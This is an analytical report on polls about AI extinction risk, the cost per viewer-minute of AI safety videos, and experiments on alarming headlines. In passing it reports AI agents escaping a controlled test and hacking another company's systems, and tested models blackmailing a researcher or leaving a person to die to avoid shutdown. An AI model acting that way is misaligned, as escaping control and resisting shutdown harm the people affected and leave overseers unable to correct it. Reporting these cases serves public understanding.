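| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, several Western countries | Up to three most likely causes of extinction, from a list | 9–16% chose robots or AI |
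| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Whether AI will cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Jain, 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Whether AI will wipe out humanity, as one of nine causes | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll of 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
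| YouGov, 2,177 US citizens, February–March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Fox News, 1,004 US registered voters, February–March 2026 | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

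YouGov's 44% for AI is less striking beside the other answers in the same survey, where 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said this of an act of God, and 25% said it of an alien invasion. Some people will apparently call almost any catastrophe likely if a pollster names it. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 Americans pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, or none, most left AI out. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. This format can understate concern about AI, because it counts a person who would put AI fourth the same as one who thinks the idea absurd.

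Questions about "concern" are ambiguous because people may answer according to how likely extinction seems or how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac's wording also included "could potentially", so respondents had to accept very little to say they were concerned. The poll's 73% result is good evidence that Americans don't find the subject ridiculous, but it doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe.

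The term "moderate risk" in Politico's survey is vague too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk. Only 37% chose one of the two higher risk levels, and some who chose "moderate" may have meant a chance of a few per cent.

The partisan split also changes with the wording. In the Fox News poll, Republicans (58%) were among the voters most likely to worry that AI will take control of humans. In YouGov's survey, which ended a day earlier, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology will end the human race (46% to 37%). Perhaps "control" makes conservatives think of governments and technology companies as well as machines.

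Pollsters can also change how pessimistic the public seems about AI in general by adding or removing a middle answer. When Gallup offered the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose it, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle option, and 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. The share who said more good was nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

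### Fearing extinction and ranking AI low

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work there. Around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, a level that Trippenbach and colleagues say has held steady across various polls. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

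A low rank for AI may understate how much people care about what it does. In its press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, the Seismic Foundation stressed a different result from the same survey, that people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job could sensibly list unemployment as the problem and leave out AI. The foundation uses this to argue that advocates should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, a proposal it has tested separately.

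Jain's poll gives a sharper contrast because the same voters answered both questions. He is director of political data at The Argument, an online magazine that polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

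| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | about 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | about 4% | about 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

A campaigner could cite the 27% who think extinction likely as proof that tens of millions of Americans are alarmed, while an opponent could cite the 6% who put AI in their top two issues, from the same survey of 3,008 people, as proof that hardly anyone cares. The two answers are only weakly connected. About 7% of voters who think extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73), and rounding could account for the whole difference. If this pattern holds for people whom a video persuades, convincing more of them that extinction is likely would barely raise AI's place among political issues.

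The title's "don't care" overstates the finding, however. Voters could pick only two issues, and a person who puts AI third may still care a great deal. Others may think extinction is likely but far off, or that no politician can prevent it. Ticking "likely" also has no consequences for the respondent, so some of the 27% may not believe it in a way that affects what they do.

### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

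Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on what people think about AI are rare. One of the better series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. During those months, the two famous open letters came out and millions of people first tried ChatGPT, so the series can't show which mattered. In late June 2026 the figure was again 52%.

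Overall concern has stayed flat, but it has changed a lot within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among people under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew's question about concern doesn't mention extinction. Young adults are the heaviest users of creators, so the rise is consistent with videos having an effect, but it is equally consistent with other explanations, such as worry about work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 61% to 73% in two years, and this is the age group now looking for first jobs.

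Pew finished its survey before several dramatic events. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. If people were indifferent because they hadn't heard the warning, or had heard it only from activists, these events should have changed public opinion.

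Public opinion moved little, if at all, on the questions that Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac repeated. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. But with samples of about 1,300, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points between two polls. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. YouGov reported larger shifts. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both describe growing worry in September.

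Comparing different polls could easily suggest a rise in concern that didn't happen. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that a technology would end the human race, and in September Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about AI and human survival. The difference in wording could explain much of that gap. A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, would better show whether concern rose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) runs one and reinterviewed 93% of its February–March respondents, but that wave ended on 19 July, before the September warnings.

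The clearest change is a political split that has opened since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Politicians may have had some influence, since Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September and President Trump rejected the idea. But the split doesn't appear in every survey. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views on AI did not closely follow party or age.

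These changes all concern the United States or Britain. Worldwide, people have become both slightly more hopeful and more nervous about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%.

### Lack of information, low priority or disagreement

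Wilson attributes scepticism about AI risk to "a lack of understanding of what the risks are", a conclusion he drew from many conversations with friends and family. He also cites the Rethink Priorities survey, in which 67% thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all. He takes this to mean that people expect AI to surpass them but haven't recognised the danger. But people could also expect engineers to keep control of very intelligent machines. In Wilson's own small study, most of the 100 participants reported more concern after reading short explanations, but there was no control group.

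Wilson's account of those conversations also supports another reading, that some people had already thought about the extinction scenario and had arguments against it. Some told him that every new technology produces predictions of catastrophe that never come true. Others said that a machine has no desires and so has no reason to turn on anyone. Wilson could argue that they hadn't heard the replies to these arguments, which he says changed some minds, though a sceptic could respond that people usually soften when a friend presses them.

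The YouGov series also fits the idea that many people have heard the argument and rejected it. Conservatives' concern hasn't grown in three years, although right-leaning American outlets have covered existential risk at least as often as left-leaning ones. A lack of information would not easily explain why liberals became so much more alarmed over the same period.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs prefer the view that people know of the danger but won't give it priority until it touches their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where polls did not show how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. On this view, a video about superintelligence changes little compared with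 what an accident or mass layoffs could change. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take "a crisis" for people to make the danger a priority.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing. Advocates of strict rules already have most of the public on their side, but lawmakers can ignore a majority that votes on other issues. Advocates therefore still have reason to campaign, but to make AI a higher priority for voters. Telling people that AI is dangerous would mostly repeat what they already think.

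But many of those people have a different danger in mind. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A campaigner who thinks loss of control is the greater threat could call this a gap in awareness, but someone who expects misuse to come first would call it good judgement.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low priority through psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The paper suggests that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. The evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and the five-country survey doesn't test them. The paper also assumes that the extinction argument is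 sound, so that only a psychological quirk could stop people from responding to it. People who find the argument weak would give the same survey answers.

### Experts and the "deficit model"

It is easiest to call the public uninformed when experts agree on what people should know. Doctors agree about the dangers of smoking, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Wilson cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers in which most put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more. Most of the public has probably never heard this striking figure. It also means that many of these researchers think such an outcome very unlikely. An honest campaign could say that experts are divided and that many take the danger seriously, which is a weaker message than "everyone dies".

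Brauner and colleagues showed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short scenarios about the future of AI, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit, and how good or bad they were overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. This counts against the assumption that people would worry more if they knew what experts know. But these averages cover everything from art to warfare, so they don't show what the experts thought about extinction. The experts may also be inclined to think well of AI because they have built careers on it.

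The researchers also estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit each contributed to a person's overall judgment. Experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than laypeople did. An expert and a layperson could therefore agree about how risky and how useful a system is and still disagree about whether it is good. More information would not remove that disagreement, because it comes from what each of them values.

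In science communication research, the "deficit model" is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. People who hold it usually want to promote a technology and expect informed citizens to accept it. Advocates of AI safety often expect the opposite, that informed citizens will become alarmed. Critics object to both versions because knowledge predicts attitudes poorly, and because people also judge risks by their values and by whom they trust. Brauner and colleagues cite a nanotechnology study of 375 laypeople and 46 experts, in which gaps in knowledge did not fully explain why the two groups saw the risks differently.

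The evidence on AI contradicts the industry's version more than the advocates'. Gallup's respondents rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI in 2026 than in 2024, but the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. But they cite others in which familiarity was associated with more trust, and the share of Gallup's respondents who thought AI did more harm than good was already 40% in 2023. None of these comparisons shows that knowledge caused the attitude, since people who are already uneasy about AI may read more about it.

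*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examined how such answers are related, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a model in which each answer depends directly on only a few others. People who were interested in AI and sought out information were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI law. Support for legal requirements depended much more on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. The researchers decided in advance that politics could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so the model can't show whether fear of AI changes how people vote.

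A sponsored video may inform people who would never have looked up the subject, but the German results give little reason to expect those viewers to then support new laws.

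## How many people creator videos reach, and at what cost

Advocates who pay creators can point to large audiences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and the sponsored SciShow episode received 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI that features Jeffrey Ladish, has 5.8 million.

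View counts can overstate how many people a video reaches, because someone who watches twice can add two views, and fans of the subject may watch everything about it. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi says that the people he has talked to who watch AI safety content on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels. Adding up the audiences of several such channels would therefore count many people more than once. This is probably less of a problem for SciShow, because most of its viewers came for science.

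ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group helps "hundreds of thousands of people" understand the risks, while two sponsored videos alone drew 3.4 million views. The more modest claim is sensible, since some viewers leave early and others already know the argument.

### Two videos by AI in Context

An advocacy group can also succeed with its own channel. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first long video retold "AI 2027", a scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. Its second covered the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports the team's spending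 and results.

| | "AI 2027" video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. Messinger attributes its success partly to its cinematic look and its presenter, a former actor, but she also thinks the topic explains much of it. A BBC video about the same scenario did unusually well for the BBC, and another YouTuber's video on it did about eight times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours also announced its video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, so some early viewers already knew the organisation.

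Before the second video came out, Messinger warned other advocates not to predict much from the first, because a more ordinary result usually follows an extreme one. The second video got less than a third of the views, and each hour of viewing cost about three and a half times as much, but it was still a large success by normal standards. The first video has since passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

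Hank Green enthusiastically recommended the second video in a written post on his own channel and told his followers to watch it twice. Messinger saw no noticeable jump in views afterwards, though she guesses that the post brought in subscribers. This is one case, and it involved a post rather than a sponsored episode, but it suggests that a famous creator's approval alone may bring fewer viewers than a video on that creator's channel.

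### The price of a minute

Donors who want to choose between such projects need some way to compare them. Marcus Abramovitch, who gives out grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, proposed one. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, took as their model GiveWell, a group that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute". A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and the adjustment makes some minutes count for more than others:

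quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Abramovitch wrote a program that collected the views and length of every video on each channel. He assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video, a figure he got from conversations with creators, unless a creator sent him the real viewing data.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It equals 1 for a random person in the world and is higher for viewers who have more influence or money, or who are about to choose a career. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10, though he would assign up to a billion to a video that only the US president watched.

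Qf, the fidelity of the message, measures how well a video gets an important point across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. If a donor would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video's Qf is one quarter. Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development and −1 to one that calls for faster development.

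Abramovitch counts unpaid work at a market rate and subtracts what a channel earns from advertisements and sponsors. Drew Spartz's channel Species cost $200,000, half of which was for about a year of his time. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, cost $750,000 over two years but earned $500,000. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had spent $4,395,132, more than all the other channels together. AI in Context's first video cost $126,000 by Abramovitch's count. Messinger's total for the same video is higher, mainly because she valued staff time at about $110,000 instead of $75,200.

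Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Species and *Cognitive Revolution* ranked highest, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, while long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations ranked eighth because of its costs, and *Doom Debates*, a debate show about AI catastrophe, ranked third from the bottom.

Advertisements do much worse than the channels. Abramovitch estimates that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing when spent on either promoting a YouTube video or a Super Bowl advertisement. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes. These comparisons favor the channels somewhat, because only the channels' figure includes a bonus for quality. Every channel received a score of at least 2 for audience quality, since anyone who watches YouTube has internet access and free time. Without that bonus, a good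 channel would still have a large advantage over advertising.

Abramovitch and Chen had a stake in this result. In his introduction, Chen wrote that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that he might start a fellowship for creators. Mox, the workspace that planned such a fellowship, later told applicants that each dollar produced about 120 viewer-minutes. But Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet and asked readers to enter their own numbers. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under its subtitle, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and the 59 comments there include corrections from several of the creators.

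Spartz wrote in one of those comments that a sponsor of a long video with a million views could expect to pay between $30,000 and $70,000, or 3 to 7 cents a view. At that rate, ControlAI would have paid roughly $48,000 to $112,000 for the collaboration with 1.6 million views. If the average viewer stayed for three minutes, ControlAI got between 43 and 100 minutes of viewing per dollar, several times what an advertisement would have bought. But a sponsor agrees on the fee before anyone knows how many people will watch, and the Inquirer's article named two of ControlAI's hits, so a fair average would also include the videos that did badly.

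### How far one film's score moves

*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about television writers who try to write a story about superintelligence, shows how the calculation works. It won the $20,000 Grand Prize in the Future of Life Institute's contest and had 507,000 views in September 2025. A commenter on the Forum assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

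4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

But the $20,000 is a prize, and the commenter didn't know whether it had covered Shepherd's costs and time. Trazzi guesses that she spent less than $20,000, perhaps less than $10,000, but he agrees that counting her time would raise the total. The share of the film that people watched is also a guess. Trazzi's viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts and about 40% of one good 12-minute video. The table applies these shares to Shepherd's film at three possible costs, and the highest, $50,000, is purely illustrative.

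| Share watched | Cost $10,000 | Cost $20,000 | Cost $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 164 | 82 | 33 |
| One third | 456 | 228 | 91 |
| 40% | 548 | 274 | 110 |

The highest result is almost 17 times the lowest, even before adjusting for the film's quality. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality score of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7. A disagreement that large about *Writing Doom* would widen the range to about 7 to 1,480 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The film would be no better than an advertisement at the low end and several times better than any good channel on the list at the high end.

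The assumed share can be far too high when a channel pays for views. Trazzi suspected that several podcasts did so, because they had tens of thousands of views and very few likes. Suppose a channel promotes an hour-long podcast at 3 cents a view. The formula credits each view with a third of the hour, or 20 minutes, which gives 667 minutes per dollar. If the people who saw the promotion left after 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch replied that he counts promotion spending as a cost and that promotion works poorly unless people also find the video on their own. Trazzi pointed out that this addresses the problem only for channels that sent Abramovitch their real viewing data.

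Some of the data were wrong. Abramovitch listed the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, including three very popular videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi put the podcast's total at about 1 million. Abramovitch had also estimated the viewing time of Trazzi's TikTok clips from their number of views, and the actual viewing time was about ten times higher. That correction raised the clips' result from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar.

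Miles had an even larger complaint. Abramovitch had estimated that Miles cost $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 per dollar. Miles said he had received only about $300,000 in grants. His channel's real total was 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for videos he had made with Computerphile, a popular channel about computing. On his numbers, he produced about 479 minutes per dollar, 15 times the original estimate. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what to count as a cost. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up to make videos, whereas Miles counted only grants. Miles's figure also leaves out whatever Computerphile spent.

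### Judging the audience and the message

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch found about 46 of them at Mox and at a regular social event, which he acknowledged tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi objected that Miles was for years almost the only YouTuber on the subject, so people who have been in the field for a while naturally name him. The answers show that Miles recruited some researchers, but they are weak evidence about his average viewer, because nobody asked the viewers who went on to do something else.

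The scores for short clips caused the sharpest argument. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a fidelity score of 0.1 because he thought clips from other people's interviews don't explain much. Trazzi first gave them 0.9. Another commenter found it hard to believe that anything people see while scrolling could score so high, and Trazzi lowered his score to 0.45, which halved the estimated value of his whole TikTok channel. He still thought the clips were worth about ten times as much as Abramovitch did. Trazzi has an obvious stake in this. Abramovitch had earlier criticised Trazzi's grant in public, and says he tends to be biased against projects that spend freely.

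Abramovitch answers all such complaints by saying that donors should enter their own weights. This is reasonable for Qm, since donors want different things, but Qa and Qf are partly questions of fact. Researchers could test viewers to find out how much of a message they took in, which donors can't learn by choosing their own weights.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, left out the quality scores and counted views as well as minutes, because he suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. The right-hand column of the table ranks channels by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar, which gives the two equal weight. Dickens used Abramovitch's original data, including its errors.

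| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi on YouTube) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
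| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 10 | 10 |

AI in Context and Species do well in every version of the ranking, and *Doom Debates* does badly. Short clips rank near the bottom if a donor pays for minutes, but at the top if the donor pays for views. The institute's podcast would drop to ninth by views if its total were 1 million.

Abramovitch accepts that later minutes are worth less, but only slightly. A commenter asked him to compare 100 million people watching a two-minute video with 4 million watching an hour-long one. He leaned towards the short video, but said he would prefer the long one if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That implies that a minute of the long video is worth at least 55% as much to him as a minute of the short one. He asked Dickens when he had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less.

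Spartz offered advertising prices as evidence, because advertisers pay for influence over an audience. He estimated that they pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, which supports Abramovitch. But Spartz's own earnings give Dickens some support. Spartz made about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so the longer video earned less than half as much per minute. Neither comparison measures influence alone, because YouTube decides how many advertisements to show.

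All the rankings are based on past results, which puts young channels at a disadvantage. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, argued that most of his show's value lies in the chance that it becomes big later. Abramovitch replied that every creator could say the same, and that past results are a fairer measure. Another commenter noted a problem in the other direction. The list contains channels that survived, so it is a poor guide to what donors would get from funding 20 beginners, most of whom may never find an audience.

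### Watching, learning and acting

One reader of the post compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, wrote that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their behaviour. He thought an honest title for the analysis would refer to cost per view. Abramovitch himself had described minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement, and he plans to give more weight to reading, which takes more effort than watching.

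In the retrospective on AI in Context, Messinger writes that the team lacks good data on who watches and whether the videos change what people do. She values an hour of watching at between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to belong to the organisation's target audience, and they probably pay less attention. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise.

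For the first video, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost about 33 cents at 1/3 and $33 at 1/300. For the second, it cost between $1.17 and $117. Messinger says even the worst case is at the lower end of what 80,000 Hours pays for such an hour in other programmes it considers worthwhile. A group with cheaper ways to find readers could reach a different conclusion from the same figures.

Trazzi thinks funders should count the actions viewers take. On 30 May 2025, a then little-known YouTube channel called Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which asked viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's website. Trazzi reports that it produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, from what people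 at both organisations told him, led to far fewer emails. He attributes the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video on the request, while many videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the description.

That explanation is plausible, but the two videos also had different audiences. Regular viewers of a small channel may be more willing to do what its creator asks than the much larger audience that YouTube sends to a popular animation. Still, the animation almost certainly had more minutes watched, so viewing figures can be a very poor guide to action.

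Trazzi proposes replacing minutes in the formula with the number of successful requests per view. He acknowledges that a person may take years to change careers, and that a link in the video's description won't record the change. Emails are an imperfect goal too. If these 2,000 emails worked no better than those from ControlAI's British subscribers, they would have won over one or two lawmakers.

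Traditional outlets may buy attention about as cheaply as creators do, even though creators' view counts are larger. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about existential risk in newspapers and magazines such as *TIME*, calculated that its work had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He said this may be too high because it relies mainly on circulation figures, and many newspaper buyers skip any given article. The Observatory also surveyed readers about whether they had changed their minds, which few of the channels on Abramovitch's list have done.

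### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The video Spartz retitled, about an Anthropic experiment, had as large an audience as AI in Context's biggest hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it reached 10 million views with "murder" in the title, but both that number and the claim that the new word drew viewers come from what Spartz told the fellows in Berkeley.

The video's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, still uses the milder verb "blackmailed" in its title. Although Spartz credited Anthropic's paper for the detail about murder, the list cites a *Newsweek* article for the line that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". It cites the appendix to Anthropic's paper for the later claim that Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 "left the human to die" more than half the time.

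Murdering someone and leaving someone to die are different accusations. Spartz seems to treat them as the same, since the script later calls some models "murderous" and cites the appendix for that too. "Left the human to die" would have made a less exciting title, but it more carefully describes what the script says the tests found. A defender could say that a system deserves the word "murderous" if it lets a person die to avoid being shut down.

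It is hard to tell how much of the audience came from the new word, because Spartz did not run a copy of the video with the old title at the same time. YouTube might have started recommending the video for another reason, or the subject might have come into the news. People also tend to repeat stories about tricks that worked, so the fellows in Berkeley were unlikely to hear about videos whose new titles made no difference.

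YouTube lets creators show different titles or thumbnails to different viewers of the same video and compare the results. Messinger calls this testing "crucial" to the success of the AI 2027 video, so she agrees with Spartz that titles matter a great deal. But after two videos, she guesses that "grabby" words like "dark reign" don't necessarily do better.

Nearly the same words can also reach far more people at one time than at another. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he published what Fortune calls a nearly identical post, which drew far fewer views. Fortune attributes the difference more to the political climate than to the argument. A creator who retitled an old video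 in the week Coxon resigned might well have credited the new title for views that came from the timing.

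## Whether a warning changes what people think: the experiments

A video with ten million views may change almost no one's mind. To test whether a warning about AI changes minds, some researchers have chosen at random who receives it. Others only questioned the same people before and after the warning. That design has no comparison group, and asking the same question twice can also bias the answers. Someone who gives an opinion on AI, reads an alarming article and then sees the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may answer accordingly. Other people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. A larger sample doesn't remove either bias.

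### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online studies with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking result afterwards.

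Participants in three groups saw five news headlines apiece, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in how well or how sensationally they were written.

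In February, people rated how capable AI is of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. In May, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The P-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards to account for the many tests they ran.

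| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
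| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The change of 0.25 on the five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and everyone else staying the same. The change on the ten-point scale was proportionally smaller, and after the adjustment it could easily be due to chance. Some of the effect may come from having read anything about AI, since the control group read nothing.

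Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. After the February study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the answers might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. Their article gives no matching figures for how the headlines affected the perceived likelihood of a catastrophe, so the headlines could have made people more convinced that AI could wipe out humanity without making them more convinced that it will.

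People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is odd if existential risk means extinction. Perhaps some people rated the impact of existential harm lower because they didn't expect it to happen, even though they were asked to suppose that it did.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

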